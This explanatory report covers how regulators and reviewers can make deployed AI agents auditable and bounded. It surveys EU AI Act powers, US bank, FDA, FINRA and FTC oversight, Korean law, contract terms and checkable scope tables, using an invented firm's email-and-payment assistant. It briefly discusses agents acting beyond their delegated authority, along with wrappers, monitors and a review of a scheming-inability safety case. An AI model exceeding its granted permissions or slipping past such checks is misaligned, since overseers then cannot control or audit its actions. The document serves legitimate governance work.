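# Auditability and Scope Limits That Regulators and Reviewers Can Require of Deployed AI Systems

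## What it means for a deployed AI system to be auditable and bounded

An AI system is auditable when it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct what it did, compare those actions with the rules that applied, and work out who was responsible. It is bounded when someone has stated its scope (the tasks, users, data, actions, amounts and conditions within which it may operate) and the system stays within it. A system can have either property without the other, since it may keep complete records of breaking its limits, or stay within them without leaving evidence that it did.

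Regulators, buyers and internal reviewers have reason to ask that AI systems be auditable and bounded, because these systems now act as well as write. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists deleting files, sending messages and issuing payments among the actions agents take. It argues that once a system can take such actions, its failures are no longer limited to bad text.

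### A firm and its assistant

Take a firm whose staff use an AI assistant. The assistant reads a client's folder, emails documents to people outside the firm, and pays suppliers. Each month it sends 2,000 external emails and makes 500 payments. The firm keeps a list of 40 approved payees. The model inside the assistant gets 2% of the emails wrong, meaning that it picks the wrong recipient or the wrong attachment. That comes to 40 bad emails a month, or about two every working day, unless something catches them. (The match with the number of payees is a coincidence.)

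The firm in this example is invented, and nobody measured the 2%. The closest published parallel is in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), where a document agent reads one matter folder and emails documents outside the firm but makes no payments. Zhao and colleagues also made up their records for teaching and ran no agent. Both examples can show how a requirement works, but they are not evidence of how often real assistants go wrong.

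### The model and the system around it

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model as the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture, which fixes how a computer combines them. It defines a system as one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects the parts. The US standards agency NIST (2026) similarly describes agent systems as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools.

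An employee asks the firm's assistant to send a contract to a client. Software combines the request, the provider's standing instructions and some files from the client's folder into one long text and passes it to the model. The model returns text, part of which names a tool, an address and a file. Other software reads that part, logs in to the mail server and sends the email. The model has no mail account and no access to the bank. Sun and colleagues make the general point that the capacity to act lies in the system.

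Most parts of a deployed system are easy to classify as inside or outside the model. Sun and colleagues count the parameters as part of the model, including small trained add-ons known as adapters. They exclude the standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the database from which the system retrieves documents, and settings such as how randomly the model picks its words. Filters are harder to classify. A filter made of hand-written rules is plainly outside the model, but some filters are trained networks with their own parameters, and they label those "maybe". The distinction doesn't matter for a requirement on the deployed system, which includes the filter either way. Here, "deployed system" means the model with its tools, permissions, controls, logs and human operators, at work on a real task, which is slightly broader than Sun and colleagues' definition.

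A document's label does not settle whether it covers the model alone or the whole system. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes product-level safety filtering. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the same problem with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use. The outside reviewers could not tell from DeepMind's paper whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. A buyer who receives test results for "the model" has to ask what that term includes before reading the scores.

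### Why requirements usually fall on the system

Suppose the assistant emails a draft contract. Sending it to the client's lawyer is routine, but sending the same words and attachment to a competitor is a breach. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) concludes from this kind of case that the harm of an action lies in the authority it uses, which the text does not contain. The paper therefore considers training a model to refuse harmful requests the wrong tool, and calls for a mechanical check outside the model, at the point of action. One objection is that the provider could list the permitted recipients in the model's instructions, and then the text would contain some of the authority. But someone would still have to maintain that list and add it to the instructions, which is work on the system rather than on the model's training.

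The same model can also behave differently depending on how it is deployed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says that prompting, retrieval, tool interfaces and user workflows shape behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess safety without considering them. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) adds that benchmark scores often fail to predict performance in deployment, though it takes this claim from earlier frameworks and offers no measurement of its own in that passage.

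In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a subscription chatbot app, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had built the app on another company's model and argued that explicit text was an inherent capability of that model. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked instead at how the developers had modified system prompts, weakened safety constraints, and designed interactions that drew out explicit exchanges. The dispute was over why the app routinely produced explicit text, since everyone could accept that the model was able to produce it.

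European law also distinguishes models from systems. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". The European Commission adds in its published answers on the Act that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, because it usually has some form of interface. The Act's requirements for high-risk uses, which include logs and human oversight, apply to systems. Companies that supply general-purpose models have separate duties.

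There are exceptions, because some defects are in the trained parameters and cannot be removed by changing the surrounding system. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have remained embedded in the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* raises another difficulty, which is that when a system depends on someone else's model, the model's maker may update it outside the system owner's control. An assistant that a risk committee approved in March may therefore be a different system in June, even if the firm has changed nothing.

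### The parties

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for private personal use. In the example, the software company that sells the assistant is the provider and the firm is the deployer. If the firm had built the assistant itself on a rented model, it would hold both roles, and the company that trained the model would be responsible only for the model.

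The EU AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. That purpose may be far wider than the one job for which a firm deploys the system, so a firm that wants tighter limits has to write its own.

A regulator is a public body with legal powers over providers or deployers. In the EU scheme, national market surveillance authorities fill this role, and an assistant that moves money may also interest a financial supervisor. A reviewer is anyone else whose consent the deployment needs, such as a buyer, an ethics committee or the firm's own risk function. Reviewers exert influence mainly by withholding consent. An auditor examines evidence and reaches a verdict, sometimes on behalf of a regulator or reviewer. The Act's "notified bodies", outside organisations that test, certify and inspect systems,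 are similar to auditors.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

A client complains that a firm's AI assistant sent her file to a stranger. Nian and colleagues, who start from a very similar case, say the firm must establish what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They distinguish three terms that are often treated as the same. Accountability is the goal, which a firm reaches when an auditor can determine compliance and assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence and checking it against policy.

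Whether a system is auditable is separate from whether anyone audits it. If a log reads "email sent, 10:02" and omits the recipient, even excellent auditors cannot tell whether the email broke a rule about recipients. Nian and colleagues call such a case undecidable, and they show that a single missing field can have this effect however many other events the system logs. A system can also keep everything an auditor needs and never be audited. Their central claim, "no agent system can be accountable without auditability", therefore gives a necessary condition for accountability but not a sufficient one.

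One account divides auditability into five conditions, from recoverable actions to records that reveal tampering. Zhao and colleagues extend the idea from single actions to general claims about a system. They consider a claim auditable when someone has specified its rule, its scope, which records are required and who writes them, and the decision rule before the check begins.

Better models do not remove the need for evidence. Nian and colleagues argue that even a perfectly aligned model (one that reliably does what people intend) cannot be audited inside a system that records too little. If the firm's model made no mistakes in March but the log was empty, the firm could not show that. A system that stops bad actions also needs records, because someone may later have to explain why it blocked one payment and let another through.

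### Structural rules, semantic rules and wrappers

A rule is structural if recorded fields are enough to tell whether it was followed. "Pay only payees on the approved list" is structural because a short program can compare the payee's account with the list's 40 entries and return yes or no. "Every payment above the cap needs a person's prior approval" is also structural if the record includes the amount, the approval, and the times of the payment and the approval. Nian and colleagues give a general form of the second rule, which requires the user's approval before each use of a certain tool.

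A semantic rule depends on meaning or effect. One example is "Disclose no confidential information." Another is that an agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer, which Nian and colleagues use as their example of what their method cannot yet decide. An email can obey every rule about names and account numbers and still identify the customer, say by mentioning the only brewery in a small town. To catch this, a person or system has to read the email and know about the town. Zhao and colleagues also list a rule against disclosing identifying information among the things that cannot be checked even when the records are in order.

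A structural rule and a semantic rule can often address the same concern. "Send documents only to addresses on the client's file" is structural, and "send documents only to people who ought to have them" is semantic. The two rules give different results in the cases that matter. Some of the assistant's 40 bad emails go to addresses that are not on any list, and a field comparison catches those. It can miss the others, which send one client's contract to another client, because both addresses are familiar and the attachment is a genuine document of the firm. The example does not specify how many of the 40 fall into each group.

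A wrapper is any software or procedure placed around a model to limit, check or correct what it does. Examples include payment software that rejects unlisted payees, a second model that reads each draft email, and a clerk's approval of payments. An action gate is a wrapper that intercepts each action before it takes effect and can stop it. An output filter is a wrapper that assesses the content of a text or a proposed action and blocks it or lets it pass. Some papers call the gate a "monitor" and the filter a "guard" or "judge", but here monitoring means only observing a system in use to find faults and changes.

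The firm's assistant contains a model that makes mistakes at a known rate, and the firm cannot retrain it. Anyone who has to approve or supervise such a deployment faces three questions:

- What can an institution demand of the provider and the deployer?
- Can a wrapper around an unreliable model meet that demand, and for which kinds of rule?
- How can anyone check that it did?

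## What each institution has the legal power to demand

The strongest legal powers over AI systems apply to particular uses and industries, so few of them cover an assistant that emails contracts and pays suppliers for an ordinary firm. If a bank ran the same assistant, or if the firm used it to sort job applications, a public authority could ask for its records, question the people who operate it and in some cases read its source code. Anyone drafting a requirement therefore needs to know early on who supervises the firm and what the firm will use the system for, since these matter much more than how advanced the model is.

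### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists these uses, which include hiring, grading students, scoring a person's credit, deciding on public benefits, and parts of policing, border control and justice. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Those laws cover medical devices, lifts and toys, among other products.

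The firm's assistant is on neither list, but it would fall under Annex III if it sorted job applications. A provider can argue that a listed system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. Under Article 6, the provider must write that argument down and show it to an authority on request.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act and narrowed the product route. A system that serves only convenience, efficiency, automation or user assistance, with no bearing on safety, no longer counts as a safety component. It still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, so the provider's label does not decide the classification.

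The same regulation postponed the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Its recitals cite delays with technical standards and national authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, just before the original start date.

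The postponement covers the classification rules, the technical requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers, so as of December 2026 no EU authority can fault a hiring system under the Act for missing documentation. Data protection and employment law, however, already apply to it.

The grace period for older products can also limit what buyers can obtain. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, later units stay exempt until the design changes significantly. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could remain outside the high-risk rules for years, so a buyer in 2029 might ask for documents that the provider never had to write. The recital leaves open whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

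### What EU authorities can see

Once the duties take effect, the provider of a high-risk system must hold technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and lets authorities assess it. Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form. Under Article 21, an authority that gives its reasons can require the provider to hand over all the information needed to show that the system conforms, along with the automatic logs the provider controls.

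Article 74 goes further by giving market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, remotely where appropriate. They can see source code only if they need it to assess conformity and have already exhausted tests and checks based on the documents and data, or found them insufficient. For example, an authority checking whether a hiring tool ignores applicants' ages would first submit pairs of applications that differ only in age, and could request the code only if the results were inconclusive. The 2026 regulation did not change either article.

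National authorities hold these powers by default. For high-risk systems that financial institutions use in providing financial services, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. The European Union has now moved supervision of some systems to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI. The Office alone supervises systems developed by the same company, or group of companies, as the general-purpose model they are built on, with exceptions that include Annex I products, critical infrastructure, and systems from financial institutions. It also supervises AI inside the very large online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office supervises a company that sells a hiring tool built on its own model, but a national authority supervises a separate software company that rents the model and sells the tool. National authorities continue to supervise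 deployers unless they belong to the provider's group.

A company doesn't have to answer a simple request from the AI Office, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. It must reply to a formal decision. The Office's officials can also enter business premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can order an operator to give access to a system and explain it, or to preserve documents, and they can appoint outside auditors. An operator under investigation may offer commitments, which the Office can make binding. This lets a supervisor enforce a promised limit on scope even if the Act contains no such limit.

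Article 99 sets the Act's general fines at up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The higher figure applies, except to small companies, which face the lower one. The AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. For a provider with €2 billion in annual turnover, that comes to about €274,000 a day.

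### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The company that trained the assistant's underlying model has separate duties that already apply. Article 53 of the AI Act requires it to keep technical documentation for the AI Office and to give certain information to companies that build systems on the model. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model through an interface or its source code, and require the company to restrict or withdraw the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, the company has until August 2027 to comply.

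These powers help the firm only indirectly, because Article 53 requires the model's maker to give information to the software company that builds the assistant but not to the firm that uses it.

### A ban that wrappers can satisfy

EU law allows providers to meet at least one legal duty with software around a model. From 2 December 2026, the European Union prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider whose system has another purpose breaks the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably.

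The recitals list refusal training, prompt guardrails, and filtering among the acceptable safeguards. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden material. A provider can therefore keep a model capable of producing such images and rely on filters, even though the ban is a semantic rule. The provider has to demonstrate that the filters work, but the regulation sets no maximum miss rate (the share of violations that a check lets through), so an authority enforcing the ban will have to decide what rate is acceptable.

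### Bank supervisors in the United States

American bank supervisors have broad powers to examine banks but almost no written rules about AI agents. The main federal agencies are the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). On 17 April 2026 they replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on quantitative models. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), describes sound practice in testing, independent challenge and monitoring, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

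Consider a bank whose AI assistant pays suppliers. The guidance excludes the assistant's language model because it is generative. It also excludes a program that rejects unlisted payees, because the agencies do not count deterministic rule-based software as a model. It would probably cover a conventional statistical fraud detector that scores each payment. The guidance may therefore cover one of the bank's safeguards but not the language model those safeguards are meant to control.

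None of this guidance is enforceable. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply. But a footnote to the Federal Reserve's text still allows action against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets the agencies order a bank to stop such practices and, in some circumstances, fine it. If a bank's AI agent paid strangers, the agencies could punish the bank for the payments, though not for ignoring SR 26-2.

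Under SR 26-2, a bank's own risk management and governance should determine suitable controls for the excluded tools. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this as leaving generative and agentic tools under the general expectations that apply to all banks. The American Banker commentary *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to resolve many of the hard questions about agents on their own.

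The agencies promised in April to issue a joint request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The request would gather opinions and impose no rules. In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described it as planned, and it is unclear whether it had appeared by December 2026. The FDIC has separately asked for comments on its IT examinations, as FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reported.

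The OCC filled part of the gap for its own examiners on 4 November, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examining banks' use of what the agency now calls super intelligence. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the term covers the same technologies as "artificial intelligence" and follows a recent executive order. The framework (OCC, 2026) covers payments, among other activities, and has parts on permitted use, vendor risk, and documentation and auditability.

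Much of the OCC's framework concerns properties that a reviewer of the firm's assistant would want. The OCC suggests that a bank state an agent's limits "in terms that can be tested", according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Examiners may also treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". On that view, an assistant that pays a genuine invoice from an unlisted supplier has failed, even though nobody lost money. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions.

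Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) predicts that payment agents will attract closer attention. The OCC gives the example that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. This ordering is sensible, and it would rank the assistant's 500 monthly payments as riskier than the text it writes.

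The framework creates no requirements either, and its advice is mostly about what a bank "may" or "could" do. Bank examinations give it weight. Federal law lets examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs, and the Bank Service Company Act extends their reach to services that contractors perform for the bank. In October 2026, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, cited unnamed sources who said examiners were asking what limits banks place on agents, whether banks can audit the agents' decisions, and how they would shut the agents down. A bank that cannot answer has a problem with its examiner even though it has broken no AI rule. The seriousness of the problem is debatable, since Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused the agencies of curbing examiners' enforcement powers, according to FedScoop.

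### Regulators of devices, brokers and consumer markets

Makers of many medical devices cannot sell them without the consent of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment can be a device. For a higher-risk device, the maker must submit evidence of safety and effectiveness. For many others, it must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA can ask for more tests and withhold its decision until it gets the results. If a company sells a device without the required clearance or approval, the government can seek to seize the product or obtain an injunction. Whether software counts as a device depends on the use its maker intends, so a general office assistant does not become one when a clinic uses it to send invoices.

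The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees brokerage firms. FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns that agents may act beyond the authority their user intended and that long chains of reasoning can make their decisions hard to trace. It suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording the model version used. The report creates no duties, but under older rules, brokers must keep communications relating to their business for at least three years (SEC Rule 17a-4), and FINRA can demand records and testimony and may suspend or expel those who don't comply (FINRA Rule 8210). If the firm were a broker, the assistant's business emails would be records whether a person or a program wrote them. It is less settled whether the prompts and discarded drafts behind them are records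 too.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate almost any business, though not banks. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices, which include false claims about what an AI product does. The FTC can issue civil investigative demands for documents and testimony, which courts can enforce, and Section 6(b) lets it order companies to file reports even when it suspects no violation. It generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company later breaks it. An order can also limit how a company uses AI, as in 2023, when the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. But the FTC has no general power to approve a system beforehand, and it usually acts after harm has occurred.

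### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, well before the EU's high-risk duties. It covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and loan screening, and requires businesses to manage risks, provide human oversight and keep documentation of these measures. The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate suspected breaches, require businesses to submit materials and order them to correct or stop a violation. Administrative fines are capped at 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars), and the ministry has announced that it will impose none for at least a year. An order to stop would affect a large provider far more than a fine. The supplier-paying assistant would probably fall outside the high-impact category under this law too.

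### What reviewers can get without statutory powers

Reviewers have most of the leverage over the firm's assistant because they can attach conditions to their consent. Before signing the contract, the firm can ask for test results, the name and version of the underlying model, and a trial account. After signing, it is entitled only to what the contract and the law provide.

Mayer Brown recommends contract terms for banks that would also suit other buyers, though the OCC requires none of them. The firm says the contract should include a delegation of authority that defines what the provider may and may not do through its agents. It should name the data, tools and accounts an agent may use and the exact threshold at which the agent must stop and ask a person. Any expansion of access should go through a formal change procedure. For higher-risk uses, the firm suggests a compromise in which the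 buyer gets a remedy only for material breaches but the provider reports every action outside the delegated authority. The reporting term is valuable because a buyer who hears only about material breaches cannot tell how often the agent exceeds its authority.

Some laws oblige the supplier to accept such terms. If the assistant's provider processes personal data on the firm's behalf, Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a contract that lets the firm audit that processing. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires EU financial companies to obtain rights of access, inspection and audit from technology suppliers that support their critical or important functions. For high-risk AI, Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, as amended in 2026, requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers on information and technical access. Suppliers of free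 and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

Article 25 also covers a firm that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. For example, a firm that adapts the assistant to rank job applicants may legally become the provider. The original seller must then hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give targeted access for testing. The seller does not have these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Buyers planning such a change can check the terms of sale for this restriction before they build.

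A public body can put its conditions in the tender documents, so that every bidder has to meet them. An internal committee can approve part of a deployment, for example by allowing the assistant to draft emails but not to log in to the bank. Such a refusal works only if someone removes the assistant's access, including any bank password it already holds.

### Where the demands stop

Trade secrets limit private reviewers much more than public ones. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges authorities to protect the confidential information and source code they obtain, but it gives a provider no general right to withhold them. A provider can refuse a customer's request for them. The Federal Reserve accepts in SR 26-2 that vendors may withhold code, data or methodology, but still regards validating the vendor's product as sound practice. Giving regulators access also carries risks. The OCC's *Joint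 Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026), which the American agencies published in July, covers how examiners should treat a bank's most sensitive material.

Data protection law restricts what anyone may collect for auditing. Complete logs of the assistant's emails would contain clients' names, disputes and finances, and the GDPR requires a purpose and a legal basis for holding that data. A supervisor with statutory powers has a basis for requesting the logs, but a prospective customer who wants to see how the assistant performed at another firm usually does not, and should ask for test records or aggregate figures instead.

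The EU AI Act applies to foreign providers that sell into the EU, but AI Office officials can enter premises only within the EU, and national law may require them to get a judge's authorisation first. If a provider's records and engineers are elsewhere, the Office has to rely on orders and fines, which work best against companies with European revenue to lose.

The hardest case is a deployer that wants to comply but cannot get the evidence. The deployer buys from a software company that rents its model from another firm, and each contract may promise less information than the one before. Even for high-risk systems, Article 13 of the AI Act entitles the deployer to instructions for use, including information on accuracy and known risks, but not to the full technical file. A rule requiring every deployer to hold the model's training documentation would therefore apply to many that have no right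 to obtain it.

Reviewers can more realistically require evidence that a deployer can produce itself. SR 26-2 takes this approach with bank vendors and recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. The firm could check 200 of the assistant's emails against the correct recipients and attachments without seeing the provider's code. At a 2% error rate, it should expect to find about four bad emails. This check cannot explain why those emails went wrong or predict what the next model update will do. If the intended use depends on those answers, the reviewer can still narrow the scope or refuse approval.

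### The powers side by side

| Institution | What it can demand | Legal force and sanction | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU national authorities | Documents, logs and data on high-risk systems; source code as a last resort | Binding; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| EU AI Office, for systems built on the provider's own model and AI in very large platforms | Information, explanations, system access, inspections | Binding; same fines, plus daily penalties up to 5% of average daily turnover | Powers since August 2026; high-risk duties on the dates above |
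| European Commission, for general-purpose models | Documents, model access, restriction or withdrawal | Binding; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC | Answers and records in bank examinations | AI guidance not binding; orders and penalties for illegal, unsafe or unsound practices | Examination powers already in force; SR 26-2 since 17 April 2026; OCC framework since 4 November 2026 |
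| FDA | Evidence before sale of many medical devices | Binding; refusal, seizure, injunction | In force |
| FINRA and SEC | Brokers' business records, information and testimony | Binding rules; suspension or expulsion; FINRA's AI advice not binding | Rules in force; advice December 2025 |
| FTC | Documents, testimony, special reports | Binding demands; orders, then penalties for breaking them | In force |
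| South Korean ministry | Materials on suspected breaches; correction or suspension | Binding; fines up to 30 million won after a grace period | 22 January 2026 |
| Buyers, committees, risk functions | Whatever the provider or deployer accepts as a condition | Contract remedies; refusal to buy or approve | Signature or approval |

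## Writing a limit on scope that can be checked

Suppose the provider says only that the firm's assistant "helps with client correspondence and payments". A reviewer can do little to narrow the deployment with that description, because almost any email could count as correspondence and every transfer is a payment. For a limit to be usable, someone must be able to describe in advance an action that would break it. Regulators and engineers usually write such limits by stating what a system is for, the conditions in which it may operate, or the tools, data and money it may use.

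### Purpose

Under the EU AI Act, the intended purpose that a provider states for a system includes "the specific context and conditions of use". The Act defines performance as the system's ability to achieve that purpose. Any other use that can be expected of people is "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The purpose also helps determine whether the system is high-risk, so a provider may be tempted to state the purpose vaguely or to exclude risky uses in small print.

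The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would defeat both tactics. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. A clause in the terms of service that forbids hiring decisions would not help a provider whose sales examples show the system sorting CVs. The guidelines are a consultation draft, and even the final version will not be binding.

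American device law uses the similar term "intended use", along with the narrower "indications for use", which cover the disease or condition and the patients. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives a hypothetical example: software that analyses images of skin lesions to aid diagnosis, which the maker validated with a specific camera and intends for primary healthcare providers. This description names a task, an input and a user. Records can show which camera took a picture and who was logged in. But whether the software aided a diagnosis or in effect made it depends on what "aid" means, and most statements of purpose contain a similarly ambiguous term.

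### Operating conditions

Engineers of self-driving cars write down an operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend the system to drive. For example, UN Regulation No. 157, as adopted in 2020, let a car keep its lane by itself at up to 60 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When the car is about to leave those conditions, it signals the driver to take over, and it stops if the driver does not respond. The limit therefore comes with a procedure for what happens when the car reaches it, which the assistant's one-line description lacks.

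In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Such a car may have no driver to take over, so the system itself must handle leaving its operational design domain. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft rules emphasised this domain and required manufacturers to show that they had validated the system for its intended scope.

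EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, is developing rules for AI that separate the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the AI component inside it. The two would differ if, for example, the firm received letters in French but the provider had tested the model only in English and German. The deployed system could still handle French letters if software passed them to a person, but a scope that listed only the firm's languages would not show that the model was untested in French.

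EASA has not told developers how to write these domains down. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) proposes a table format for both. A table also suits an office assistant, because a condition is harder to leave vague when it has its own row.

### Permissions

Permissions list the tools, folders, recipients, amounts and hours a system can use. The usual guide is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list least privilege first among ten principles for managing agents in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research.

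A reviewer can check permissions before the system runs. In the teaching case by Zhao and colleagues, the tool list lets the document agent email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. A reviewer can find that mismatch by reading the configuration, but cannot learn from it what the agent later sent.

Permissions do not cover the reasons for an action, so an assistant allowed to email one lawyer can still send that lawyer the wrong document. Zhao and colleagues' example policy largely addresses this problem by tying each approval to a recipient and to the attachment's hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A person makes the semantic judgement beforehand, deciding whether the document should go to that recipient. Comparing fields can then show whether the email matched the approval.

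That is a lot of work for a firm that sends 2,000 emails a month, or about 95 every working day. The policy reduces the work by covering only external emails with attachments and by letting a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. The firm could also apply the policy only to its most sensitive clients.

### When the system or its use changes

An approval covers the system as it stood on a certain day, so each of these methods needs a rule for later changes. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". This is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider that plans and documents its updates at the outset can avoid a new assessment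 for each one.

The definition is hard to apply to a new version of a language model because a provider may not know whether an update affects compliance until it has tested the updated system. The provider therefore needs to run the tests before deciding that the change was minor.

A deployer that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk can become its provider. According to the European Commission, a provider's duties also fall on anyone who puts their own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, or who substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards.

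A company can change an AI system's purpose without any engineering. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant, but someone at a company screens CVs with it anyway. The company would then have changed the purpose. A lawyer quoted in the article calls the provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without noticing. The consequences are less clear when an employee acts against the company's own policy. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this part of the Act.

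The FDA has the most developed method for approving changes in advance. Under a 2022 amendment to American device law, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without returning for permission each time. The agency's 2024 guidance, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) that updated it, recommend three parts:

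- A description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA wants few of them, each specific enough to test.
- A modification protocol fixes the data, retraining methods, tests and pass marks for each change, and how the maker will release the update and inform users.
- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. In the skin-lesion example, the maker may add smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification. It must file a new submission before adding a heat-sensing camera, which the plan did not mention, or offering the software directly to patients.

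A change that improves performance can still fall outside the plan and require a new submission. In another of the FDA's invented examples, a maker retrains a hospital monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable. The plan covers retraining to reduce false alarms, but the new version can also predict instability before it begins. The maker has to apply again before it can advertise that ability, because nobody had agreed on how to test it. A maker also needs a new submission if it makes a planned change but departs from the planned method. For example, a maker of ventilator software retrains it for a group of patients, as planned, but checks the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

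Neither regime covers the firm's assistant, so no law specifies when a change to it requires new approval. The firm can borrow the FDA's method and write the permitted changes into the scope.

### A one-page scope for the assistant

The table replaces the provider's one-line description. All its names, dates and amounts are invented.

| Line | Limit | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Write and send emails on open client matters; pay invoices the firm owes | Semantic |
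| System | The software version, model version and tool list in the approval record | Structural |
| Users | Staff on the access list | Structural |
| Tools | Read a folder, send an email, submit a payment; no others | Structural |
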